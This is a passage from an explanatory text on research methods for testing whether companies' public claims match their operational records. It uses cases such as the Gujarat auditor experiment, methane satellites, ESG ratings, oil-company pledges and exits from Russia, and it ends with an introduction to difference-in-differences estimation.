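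The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. An analyst who knew only the industry total might have credited the programme with the decline.

King and Lenox also needed the number of employees at each site, so they linked the inventory to Dun & Bradstreet, a commercial business register. Many sites had given the EPA their head office's identification number, or had dropped zeros from their own. A program that compared postcodes, industries and company names matched 3,606 of 4,221 sites, and the study left out the other 615. Researchers have the same difficulty when they link registers of staff, investment or ownership to companies' claims. Companies rarely falsify a business register to impress campaigners, but what counts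 as one company may differ between registers.

### How companies arrive at their figures

Many of the numbers in the inventory are calculations. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe sites that estimate a release by subtracting the amount of a chemical in their products from the amount they bought. Suppose a plant buys 1,000 tonnes of solvent and ships 990 tonnes in its paint. It reports a release of 10 tonnes, but an honest error of 1 percent in its purchase records could mean the true release was zero or 20 tonnes.

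The EPA checks the reports. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, staff call the sites with the largest increases or decreases since the previous year, the largest releases to air or water, or suspiciously low figures for chemicals that evaporate easily. These calls should catch a plant that invents a large improvement, but they are less likely to catch one that consistently understates its releases by a third.

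The government can also change what the record covers. In December 2006 the EPA allowed more sites to file a short form in place of a detailed report, as GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities* describes. A researcher who added up the detailed reports before and after such a change could mistake the missing reports for a drop in pollution. The list of chemicals can change too, so King and Lenox counted only chemicals that had been on it throughout.

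De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Plants had reported large drops, but the monitors did not always show similar ones. This suggests that the reported totals fell faster than the pollution. It does not prove that any particular plant misreported, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic, neighbouring factories and sources upwind.

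De Marchi and Hamilton added a test that looks only at the digits. In many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share for each digit *d*:

share of numbers starting with *d* = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30 percent of the numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. People who make numbers up tend to spread the first digits more evenly. If the monitored concentrations of a chemical follow the expected pattern, the plants' reports on that chemical should too, but the reports for lead and nitric acid did not.

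The digit test needs no new measurements, but a plant can easily pass it with false figures. A plant that multiplied all its true figures by 0.7 would leave the digit pattern intact. Honest plants can also fail the test if they all round their estimates or use the same standard formula.

These doubts are less serious for King and Lenox's result because it compares rates of improvement, which would hardly change if every plant understated its releases by a constant share. The result would be in doubt only if non-members' reports became less honest over the years while members' did not. King and Lenox raise the possibility that members report more carefully and so look dirtier than they are, but they could not test this with the inventory alone.

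### When companies police themselves

Responsible Care had no penalties, so its failure leaves open whether self-regulation works better when a government is watching. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

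The finding about threats seems to conflict with King's later argument, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (published by the Tuck School of Business), that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The two may be compatible. A standing threat to a whole industry gives each company a reason to keep its promises, whereas a company that makes a promise when it already faces a penalty may only be trying to avoid that penalty. If so, a promise made under direct threat is weaker evidence of later conduct, and a site's past violations are a better guide than its statement.

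Inspection records, the usual source for past violations, are biased because inspectors find more violations where they look more often. A site with ten citations may be no worse than one with two that was inspected less often. Violations per inspection is a fairer measure than a plain count, but it can still mislead if inspectors choose sites because of complaints.

The chemical industry responded to its critics partly by adding more outside checking. By 2002 it had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's later article notes that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. How much this helps depends on the third party's incentives.

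### Why paid auditors reported numbers just under the limit

Certificates from outside auditors are among the most common records of corporate conduct, but two firms with the same certificate might run their factories quite differently. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied Chinese firms with ISO certificates, which attest that a company follows an international management standard. They found that the firms chose how fully to comply, depending partly on how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected.

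The best evidence on what goes wrong comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme has required highly polluting plants there to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

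Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had independent engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, usually within a few weeks. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. About 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings.

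This bunching could have had an innocent explanation. Plants might have run their filters just hard enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit at the level most plants had already reached. In either case, the rechecks would have bunched in the same place.

The auditors' behaviour makes sense given how plants paid them. A proper audit at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants in the comparison group reported paying about 24,000. At that price many auditors were probably not taking all the samples, but they still had to report figures. A figure above the limit could lose them the client, while a very low one might attract attention and would have required real samples to back it up. A figure just under the limit cost little to produce and was unremarkable. Some plants were much cleaner than their audits stated, which is hard to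 explain by bribery but makes sense if nobody measured.

The Board considered the audits too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. According to a Harvard Kennedy School (2016) teaching case, manufacturers challenged the scheme in court, arguing that the Board had never done anything with the reports. In 2010 the court kept the scheme and ordered the Board to use the reports.

### Changing who assigns, pays and rechecks

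Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to test new rules at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new rules and left the others under the old ones. The changes depended on one another, as the table shows.

| Change | What it did | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | Plants could no longer shop for a lenient auditor | A low fee would still not cover the sampling |
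| A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | Pay covered the work and did not depend on the result | Auditors could pocket the money and skip the work |
| Engineering colleges rechecked 20 percent of readings without warning | A false reading might come to light | Lenient auditors would still win more clients |
| In the second year, pay depended on accuracy | The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees and the worst quarter 35,000 | Without rechecks, nobody could measure accuracy |

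Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

The results also show how strongly a report of compliance indicates actual compliance. Under the old rules, the rechecks found 56 percent of readings across all pollutants compliant, while auditors reported about 85 percent. If auditors always reported compliant readings as compliant, they also passed about 65 percent of the readings that broke the limit. A favourable report was then only 1.5 times as likely for a compliant reading as for one that broke the limit. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 7 under the new rules. An analyst with no other information should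 therefore have given little weight to a favourable report under the old rules, but should have been fairly confident in one under the new rules.

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers it to 0.11. Those plants also had long records of violations, which gives Duflo and colleagues reason to think the high readings were genuine.

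Pollution fell almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because even with honest audits the Board rarely imposed serious penalties on plants slightly over the limit. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was over the limit by less than half, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

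A researcher with only the audit reports would have concluded the opposite. The auditors' readings were higher under the new rules, so the plants that had cleaned up looked dirtier than those that had not. Whenever a company accepts stricter auditing as part of its response to pressure, its record may similarly get worse in the year its conduct improves. Analysts should not compare figures from before and after a change of auditor without some independent measurement.

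The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported readings rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but there was no randomly chosen group without it. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the Board reformed its system in 2015, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists random allocation and a predetermined fee among the changes. By the researchers' reasoning, those two changes would achieve little unless somebody also rechecks the readings. The same questions about who assigns, pays and rechecks apply to outside evaluators of AI models.

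### Checking methane from orbit

Satellite measurements do not depend on access to a company's sites or on its choice of auditor. Methane is a good test case because reported emissions are often not measured. Bloomberg's *Methane from Oil and Gas Are Worse Than Reported to UN* (2023) explains that countries estimate their emissions by multiplying production and use by standard emission factors, which represent what equipment might normally release.

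A record of emissions calculated from standard factors can be nearly useless for judging a company's response to pressure. If an operator has 1,000 valves, and the standard factor assumes a small leak from each, its calculated emissions will be the same whether it finds and repairs the 50 worst leaks or dismisses its repair crew.

MethaneSAT, a satellite belonging to the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, measured methane directly. MethaneSAT's *First look system wide view* (2026) puts methane emissions from oil and gas 50 percent above the figures in two widely used inventories, one of them the EPA's. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data from satellite tracking methane releases* (2026), the satellite observed 45 producing regions with half of the world's onshore output between May 2024 and June 2025.

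Oil & Gas Watch describes this as major operations underreporting their emissions, but the comparison doesn't show that, because the inventories are estimates for whole countries and regions, and a region contains many operators. According to AllMind's summary of *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field*, the satellite measured 410 tonnes an hour in the Permian Basin, America's largest oil field, against the EPA's estimate of 104. A fourfold gap is alarming, but one company might account for most of it and another for none. The Gizmodo story of the same name reports that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked eight companies in the basin for their own estimates and measurement methods. Their answers would be easier to compare with measurements of their own sites than with a basin total.

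The MethaneSAT report has other limits. Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* relays the criticism that the report gives a single figure for each basin's emissions intensity, with no range of uncertainty. The team has also lost contact with the satellite, so it cannot follow a basin over time or check whether a company has kept a promise to cut its leaks. The Environmental Defense Fund is independent of the oil companies, but it campaigns on methane and has an interest in the results. Publishing the raw data and methods would let others check its work.

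Stavropoulou, Lorente and colleagues (2026) make a more useful comparison in *Assessing OGMP 2.0-reported asset-level methane emissions using independent atmospheric measurements*. Their pilot study compares the figures a company reported for its own sites in the Greater Green River Basin, under a United Nations methane programme, with measurements of the air. One of the researchers works for an operator, Jonah Energy, which probably made it easier to get detailed site data. But companies with something to hide are less likely to volunteer, so good results from such pilots may not hold for the industry as a whole.

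### A checklist for any record

An analyst can ask the same five questions about an emissions report, a payroll file or a safety audit. Few records do well on all five, so it helps to find a second record with different weaknesses.

- Independence: who chose and paid the people who produced the record, and who can dismiss them? Does anyone recheck their work?
- Coverage: which sites, years and activities are missing, and are they likely to be the worst ones? In Gujarat, roughly 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a given year.
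- Timing: does the record start before the pressure did, and did the company know when someone would measure? Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day.
- Cost of falsifying: how many people would have to cooperate in a lie, and what would they lose if it came out? An auditor can invent a reading alone, but a false payroll has to survive the tax office and the employees.
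- Fit with the claim: does the record measure what the company promised, at the same sites and in the same units? The Toxics Release Inventory could test whether Responsible Care's members cut their toxic releases. It could not test their promises about emergency planning or worker safety.

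## Measuring the gap between statements and conduct

A *gap measure* is a number that expresses how far a company's claims exceed its operational record. To calculate one, a researcher must choose which claim to compare with which record, then put the claim on a common scale with figures such as spending or payroll. These choices can matter more than the quality of the data. Two groups of researchers who studied Western companies in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine reached opposite conclusions, largely because they looked at different records.

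### Pay plans that awarded nothing

Some policies take effect only when a company takes a further step after adopting them, so a researcher can check whether the company took it. Long-term incentive plans are an example. In the 1980s, investors pressed American companies to tie executives' pay more closely to performance. Many companies announced plans that would pay the chief executive in shares or cash for meeting profit targets over three to six years. Such a plan has no effect until the board makes a grant under it, which gives the executive an award to earn.

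*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) followed 408 large and medium-sized US companies and found 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991. In 102 of these cases, the company announced no grants. Westphal and Zajac also searched the later years of their data in case some of these companies were only slow, but every company that ever made grants had done so in the year it adopted the plan.

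Over the two days around the plan's announcement, share prices rose more than expected both at companies that made grants (by 1.85 percent) and at companies that made none (by 2.13 percent). The wording seems to have mattered more than the grants. About half the companies explained that the plan would align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders. Among companies that made no grants, shares gained 2.83 percent at those that gave this explanation and 1.37 percent at those that didn't. A rise in the share price is therefore poor evidence that a company has changed anything.

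Unused plans may also have protected chief executives from other reforms. Investors wanted companies to stop letting chief executives also chair the board. Westphal and Zajac estimate that companies that had adopted a plan in the previous three years but made no grants had less than half the odds of separating the two jobs, compared with companies that had no plan. A chief executive powerful enough to block the grants might also have been powerful enough to keep both jobs, but the estimates account for several signs of the board's power.

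Comparing adoption with use shows whether a company used what it adopted, but not how much. Grants in the study ranged from 2 to 93 percent of the chief executive's total pay, and even a grant of 2 percent counted as substantive. Recording the size of each grant would have revealed such token changes. The method also requires a definite moment of use, which a promise to "consider the climate in every decision" lacks.

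### Subtracting conduct from claims

Where a policy has no such step, researchers often give each company one score for its claims and another for its conduct. They standardise both, so that 0 is the average company and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and then subtract:

gap = standardised claims − standardised conduct

In *The Complementarity and Substitution Effects of CSR-Focused Governance Mechanisms on CSR Decoupling*, Abweny, Afrifa and Iqbal (2024) used a version of this measure that Hawn and Ioannou developed in 2016. The measure counts 24 "external" actions, which are disclosures and claims, and 21 "internal" actions, which concern the company's own policies. Abweny and colleagues put both counts on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the previous year's internal score from the current year's external score.

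The average gap depends on how hard the items on each list are, so the average of −0.279 across 2,163 yearly observations of British companies does not establish that the typical company did much more than it said. Adding easy internal items would lower every company's gap even if no company changed its conduct. Only differences between companies are very informative, and even those can be misleading.

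Suppose one firm scores 2 for claims and 1 for conduct, while another scores 0 and −1. Both have a gap of 1, but the first makes many claims and behaves better than most firms, while the second makes an average number of claims and behaves worse than most. The gap alone doesn't show this difference, which would matter to anyone choosing an employer or a supplier.

One alternative is to use *residuals*, the differences between a company's actual score and the score that a regression predicts for it. A researcher can predict claims from conduct and treat the residual as excess talk, or predict conduct from claims and measure how far the company falls short of the prediction. With standardised scores, the prediction is the other score multiplied by the correlation between the two. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3.

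| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2 | 0 |
| Conduct | 1 | −1 |
| Gap: claims − conduct | 1 | 1 |
| Excess talk: claims − 0.3 × conduct | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Shortfall in conduct: 0.3 × claims − conduct | −0.4 | 1 |

The two residuals, excess talk and shortfall in conduct, rank the firms in opposite orders. The first firm talks far more than its conduct would predict, but it also behaves better than most firms that talk as much. Excess talk is the right measure for a regulator of advertising, while the shortfall in conduct is better for someone deciding whether to rely on a company's promises. When claims and conduct are only weakly correlated, excess talk mostly measures how much a company says. Subtracting the conduct score from the claims score gives the same answer as the residuals only if the correlation is perfect.

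The safer alternative is to model claims and conduct separately. If the question is how companies respond to pressure, the researcher estimates two equations:

claims = a₁ + b₁ × pressure + error

conduct = a₂ + b₂ × pressure + error

A symbolic response shows up as a positive b₁ with b₂ near zero. A study of the gap alone can estimate only the difference, b₁ − b₂. If that difference is zero, pressure may have changed nothing or raised claims and conduct equally. The same ambiguity affects Abweny and colleagues' finding that companies with a board committee on social responsibility had smaller gaps. Such companies may do more than others or only claim less.

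### Diversity talk and the workforce

Measuring the gap by subtraction has problems even with better records of conduct, as a study of American companies' statements about diversity shows. In *Diversity Washing*, Baker, Larcker and colleagues (2024) counted diversity-related words in about 1.4 million documents that companies had filed with the US markets regulator between 2008 and 2021. They compared the counts with estimates of each company's workforce from Revelio Labs, a data firm that collects online profiles and CVs. Revelio infers gender and race from names and locations, so some of its guesses will be wrong, but a company cannot easily alter the data to look better.

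The average number of diversity words rose fivefold over the period, while the share of employees who were women or non-white rose modestly. Companies with more diverse workforces talked about diversity more, but the make-up of the workforce explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how much companies talked about it.

Baker and colleagues ranked companies each year by how much they talked about diversity and by how diverse their workforces were, then subtracted the workforce percentile from the talk percentile. They called a company a "diversity washer" if the result was above zero, as it was about half the time. Because both ranks are relative, some companies would probably land above zero even if all of them described their workforces honestly. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that zero has no special significance. The gap had a standard deviation of 39.6 points, compared with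 about 41 if talk and workforce diversity were completely unrelated.

The weak relationship could mean that many companies mislead their investors, or that the word count is a poor measure of what companies say about their workforce. The median company used only three diversity words a year, so a few extra sentences could move it far up the ranking. Many of the words appeared in documents sent to shareholders before annual meetings. Since 2009, companies have had to explain in these documents whether they consider diversity when choosing directors. Even if a company wrote only about its board, its words would be compared with the diversity of its entire workforce.

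Baker and colleagues ran several tests of whether the gap identifies insincere companies. In one, the odds of a penalty for discrimination were about 38 percent higher for diversity washers than for other companies. This test has the same weakness as subtraction in general, because companies with less diverse workforces tend to have larger gaps and might also incur more penalties whatever they write.

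A test of later hiring is more convincing because it holds the current workforce constant, so a larger gap means more talk. Three years later, the share of junior staff who were women or non-white was about 1.4 percentage points lower at diversity washers than the comparison with other companies would predict. If the talk had been aspirational, that share should have risen. The effect is small, however, and many of the study's results disappear when Baker and colleagues compare each company only with itself over time. The measure is therefore better for comparing companies than for detecting change within one.

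The programmes a company runs fall between its talk and its results. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly linked a survey of 708 private workplaces to the workforce figures those workplaces had reported to the US government between 1971 and 2002. The survey asked when each workplace had introduced common diversity programmes, which let them see whether more white women, black women and black men became managers afterwards.

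Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' performance reviews did the least to raise these numbers. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers made someone responsible for progress, through a plan, a committee or specialist staff. The other programmes also worked better in these workplaces.

An auditor could have confirmed that the training courses took place, so an analyst comparing adoption with use would have classed them as substantive. They are better described as means-ends decoupling. The finding on committees also complicates Westphal's account of sustainability committees that meet too late to affect decisions. The existence of a committee is weak evidence of either a symbolic or a substantive response until an analyst knows what the committee has the power to change.

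### Why ratings make weak conduct data

Collecting a record for every claim is slow, so many researchers instead use ratings of corporate responsibility, which commercial agencies sell as ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings. These provide numerical scores for thousands of companies, but they do not reliably measure conduct.

ESG rating agencies disagree with one another. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six of them and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their scores. At that level, one agency's score accounts for less than a third of the variation in another's. Agencies differ in which subjects they cover and how much weight they give to each, but more than half of the disagreement came from measuring the same subject differently. One agency might judge a company's treatment of its workers by staff turnover,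 and another by the number of lawsuits. A researcher who switches agencies may therefore find the largest gaps between statements and conduct at different companies.

Averaging several ratings would reduce random disagreement but not errors the agencies share, and many agencies draw on what companies publish about themselves. Baker and colleagues sorted companies into a grid by how much they talked about diversity and how diverse their workforces were, then compared the average ratings in each cell. Scores from two large agencies, Refinitiv and Sustainalytics, were higher for companies that talked more about diversity but had no visible relationship with workforce diversity. The grid keeps the two variables separate, so this result does not have the weakness of a subtraction score.

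Rating agencies differ in how they score a company that discloses nothing. Some give it the average score for its industry, while others assume the worst. Refinitiv's published method lowers a company's score for not reporting on important subjects, so a company can raise its score by publishing more without changing its operations.

When a gap measure uses such a rating for conduct, company claims affect both sides of the subtraction. Suppose a rating reflects talk and true conduct equally. If a company raises its talk by 2 points and changes nothing else, its rating rises by 1, so the measured gap grows by 1 instead of 2. The companies that talk most benefit most from this error. Abweny and colleagues took their data on both internal and external actions from one ratings database, which analysts compile from public information. They used individual items instead of summary scores, which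 helps, but a self-reported policy is still closer to a claim than a payroll record or a pollution reading is.

### Four oil companies, pledge by pledge

If a company gets one score for everything it says and another for everything it does, a kept promise on one subject can cancel out a broken promise on another. Comparing each pledge with a record of the company's conduct on the same subject avoids this. *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) examines the words in the four companies' annual reports, their strategies and their investments from 2009 to 2020.

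The researchers counted 39 terms relating to climate and clean energy. BP's use of climate change terms rose from 22 to 326, and Shell's mentions of "renewable" rose from 3 to 91. Chevron's language changed little. In every year except 2020, ExxonMobil published only short summary reports, which probably inflated the frequency of its climate terms.

Li and colleagues assessed strategies by asking 25 questions about each company in each year, 14 about pledges and disclosure and 11 about actions. A company scored 1 if the evidence supported a move to clean energy, −1 if it contradicted one and 0 if there was no evidence. The negative scores are useful because a checklist of good deeds would not show that a company was also expanding its oil business. Pledge scores rose at all four companies, especially at BP and Shell after 2016, but action scores lagged behind, and those of Chevron and ExxonMobil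 never rose above zero.

The gap is probably wider than these scores indicate, because seven of the eleven "actions" do not require any change in operations. A company can meet five of them by drawing up detailed plans, one by joining an industry climate group, and one by publishing its spending on clean energy. The other four are cutting output because of the climate, cutting exploration, applying a carbon price to the company's own investment decisions, and putting at least 1 percent of its capital spending into clean energy.

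Comparing individual pledges with what the company then did is more persuasive than comparing the totals. Shell said it would invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but it disclosed a figure only for 2020, which was $0.9 billion. BP pledged in its 2019 report to shift investment away from fossil fuels, and in the same year it added 58,000 square kilometres to the area it could explore for new oil and gas. BP may have negotiated some of that access before it made the pledge, so its exploration in later years would be a fairer test. Shell's missed target is harder to excuse because Shell had committed to an amount and a date.

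From 2010 to late 2018, clean energy made up only a little over 2 percent of BP's capital spending, 1.33 percent of Shell's and less than a quarter of 1 percent at each American company. None of the four published consistent annual figures, so Li and colleagues relied on outside estimates. These estimates included carbon capture, which made up a large part of the total for Shell and Chevron, so those two companies' shares would have been even smaller without it.

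Ranking the four companies by output alone would have produced a strange result. ExxonMobil was the only one whose oil and gas production fell consistently, by about 17 percent between 2011 and 2020. Yet it was one of the two that had not pledged to reach net zero, and it argued openly against cutting production. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to market conditions. The company's spending, exploration and stated reasons together are better evidence of whether it was changing its business than its production volume is.

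### Who left Russia?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, governments, journalists and campaigners pressed Western companies to leave Russia. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of the Yale School of Management and his team published a running list of the companies' responses. According to The Politic's *Sonnenfeld's Data War*, he wanted to separate companies that had made empty announcements from those that had permanently closed shops and factories. By early 2023, the team had counted more than 1,000 companies that had curtailed their operations in Russia, and called this an "exodus".

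Evenett and Pisani (2023) used ownership data instead in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*. They identified 1,404 companies from the European Union and the G7 countries that owned 2,405 active subsidiaries in Russia at the time of the invasion, and looked for confirmed sales. By late November 2022, only 120 of the companies, about 8.5 percent, had divested at least one subsidiary (The Moscow Times, 2023).

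According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an early version of the ownership paper said its findings did not amount to a corporate "retreat", let alone an exodus. The Yale group accused Evenett and Pisani of using "fabricated" data and spreading misinformation that helped Russian propaganda. Sonnenfeld, Mylovanov and colleagues (2023) repeated the charge of fabrication in the subtitle of a paper defending their own count. But both headline figures could be correct, because the records classify the same company differently.

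| What the company did | List of curtailed operations | Ownership data |
|---|---|---|
| Announced an exit but kept trading | Curtailed, unless someone checked | Stayed |
| Closed every shop but found no buyer | Curtailed | Stayed |
| Sold one of its five subsidiaries | Curtailed | Divested |
| Stopped exports, having owned nothing in Russia | Curtailed | Not in the data |

The case for ownership data is that a company can reverse a suspension in a week but cannot easily undo a sale. Evenett and Pisani argued in The Jordan Times that what matters is how far companies have pulled out. This fits the definition of a substantive response as one that is costly and difficult to reverse. Announcements also cost companies little, so a list that relies on them will count some companies that changed very little. The Yale team tried to guard against this by reading local Russian publications and having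 people in Russia photograph and film what companies were doing.

Curtailed operations should count because a company can stop trading long before it can sell, and may never be able to sell. The Conversation later published an article on "trapped" subsidiaries that drew on follow-up research to the ownership study. The Danish brewer Carlsberg struggled to sell its Russian business until the government seized it in August 2023. The ownership data would have classed Carlsberg with companies that had never tried to leave. Evenett and Pisani also counted only the sales they could confirm, so they recorded a company as staying if they missed its sale.

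Even within the ownership data, the size of the retreat depends on what is counted. The University of St.Gallen (2023) reports that companies with confirmed exits accounted for 6.5 percent of the pre-tax profit of all EU and G7 firms operating in Russia, but 15.3 percent of their employees. The companies that left tended to be less profitable and to employ more people than those that stayed. The retreat therefore looks smaller when measured by profit, which affects tax payments to the Russian government, than when measured by jobs.

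The right record of a company's conduct depends on what the people applying the pressure asked for. If they wanted to cut the Russian government's income, the best evidence is the tax that each company's Russian business paid before and after the invasion. If they wanted Western goods off the shelves, the best evidence is sales and shipments. Ownership best shows whether a departure is permanent, although an analyst should check for a contract that lets the seller buy the business back. Researchers should choose the record before looking at the results, so that they can't pick whichever one supports the verdict they prefer.

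## Showing that pressure caused the change

If market conditions explain why ExxonMobil's oil and gas output fell in the 2010s, the campaigners pressing oil companies to produce less can't take credit for it. A good operational record shows that a company's conduct changed. To show that pressure caused the change, a researcher also needs the *counterfactual*, which is what the company would have done without pressure. The researcher has to estimate this from other companies or other years, because nobody can observe the same company both with and without pressure in the same year.

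### Why a change after a campaign need not be a response

Activists target some kinds of companies more than others. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and found that those with more employees and more press coverage faced more boycotts and more shareholder proposals on social issues. (A shareholder proposal is a written demand that an investor submits for a vote at the annual meeting.) Such companies probably also have more lawyers and bigger sustainability departments, so they might have changed sooner than others even without a campaign.

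Campaigns also tend to start when something has gone badly wrong. Suppose a refinery normally releases about 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, a faulty valve pushes the figure to 130, and a campaign begins. The next year's figure will probably be close to 100 again whatever the campaigners do. This drift of extreme values back towards the average is called *regression to the mean*. Someone who only compared the figures before and after the campaign would credit it with a cut of about 30 tonnes.

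Companies may also act before anyone targets them. Fairchild, Hawn and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Inequality, Social Movement, and Company Actions*, found 632 actions on gender inequality at 424 companies between January 2015 and June 2020. They separated reactive actions, which followed criticism or a lawsuit aimed at the company, from proactive ones. On average, companies took twice as many actions after the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment took off in 2017 as before, though most were symbolic. If a company acted early because it saw others being accused, the figures from before it was targeted already include part of its response.

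Finally, fuel prices, new technology and new laws can change the conduct of every company in an industry in the same year, including companies that activists ignore.

### Subtracting the change at other companies

*Difference-in-differences* deals with shared changes by using untargeted companies to estimate the counterfactual. The researcher calculates how much the outcome changed at targeted companies and subtracts the change at the others:

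effect = (targeted after − targeted before) − (others after − others before)

Here are invented averages for the year before a campaign and the year after:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, targeted companies | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Claims, other companies | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Emissions, targeted companies | 100 | 94 | −6 |
| Emissions, other companies | 100 | 95 | −5 |

The effect on claims is 8 − 2 = 6. The effect on emissions is −6 − (−5) = −1, an extra cut of only 1 percentage point. On these figures, the campaign mostly increased claims and did little to reduce emissions. A targeted company could truthfully announce that it had cut emissions by 6 percent since the campaign began, but five sixths of that cut would have happened without the campaign.

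Even the cut of 1 may be due to chance differences between the companies sampled. Suppose each group has 50 companies, and the change in emissions has a standard deviation of 5 across companies. The standard error of the effect is then 5 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 1, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from an extra cut of about 3 to an extra rise of about 1. The campaign may have had no effect on emissions, or it may have accounted for half of the cut. A statistically insignificant effect on emissions therefore doesn't show that the response was purely symbolic.

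Spillovers can also distort the comparison. If the other companies cut their emissions partly because they feared being targeted next, comparing the targeted companies with them understates the campaign's effect. If both groups' emissions would have fallen only to 98 without the campaign, then the campaign cut the targeted companies' emissions by 4. Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of being targeted, which can be much smaller than the effect of the campaign existing at all.

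### The parallel-trends assumption

The method relies on the *parallel-trends assumption* that, without the campaign, the average outcome at targeted companies would have changed by the same amount as at the others. The two groups do not need to start at the same level.

Because activists prefer large companies, the estimated effect can depend on whether emissions are compared in tonnes or percentages. Suppose targeted companies go from 200 to 190 tonnes while smaller, untargeted ones go from 100 to 95. The campaign seems to have produced an extra cut of 5 tonnes, but both groups fell by 5 percent, so in percentages the effect is zero. The researcher has to decide, preferably before seeing the results, whether it is more plausible that the two groups would have changed by the same number of tonnes or by the same percentage without the campaign.

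Researchers can't test the assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened without the campaign, but they can look for signs that it is false. They usually use an *event study*, which estimates the difference between the groups separately for each year before and after the campaign. The differences should stay roughly constant until the campaign begins. If targeted companies were already cutting emissions by 1 unit a year more than the others, the effect of 1 in the table is the old trend continuing. Steady differences before the campaign are encouraging, but in a small sample the data may be too noisy to reveal a trend.

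Researchers can also check for effects where there should be none, such as in a year before the campaign started or on an outcome the activists never mentioned. The best way to check for regression to the mean is to compare the targeted companies with others that had an equally bad year but faced no campaign.

In finance, an "event study" instead measures how share prices move around an announcement. Fairchild and colleagues ran one and found that investors reacted negatively to symbolic actions taken under pressure and did not react to the other types. Such a study measures investors' opinion, which is a poor guide to what companies do, as the unused executive pay plans showed.

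### Campaigns that start in different years

Campaigns rarely all start at the same time. The boycotts in McDonnell and King's study of press releases were spread over sixteen years. Researchers often handle this by putting every company and year into one regression that adjusts for each company's usual level and each year's average. The resulting estimate can be wrong because the regression may use companies that activists have already targeted as the comparison group for later targets.

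Suppose activists target company A in 2020 and company B in 2022, and each campaign makes emissions fall by an extra 2 units every year from then on. Between 2021 and 2022, B's emissions fall by 2 because of its new campaign, and A's fall by 2 because of its old one. Subtracting A's change from B's gives an estimated effect of zero, although both campaigns worked. If A's cuts were growing each year, B's campaign would appear to have raised emissions.

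The remedy is to compare each newly targeted company only with companies that activists have not yet targeted or never target. The researcher then averages the results separately for each year after a campaign begins. These averages show whether the effect grows or fades, which a single average would hide.

### Factory wages in Indonesia

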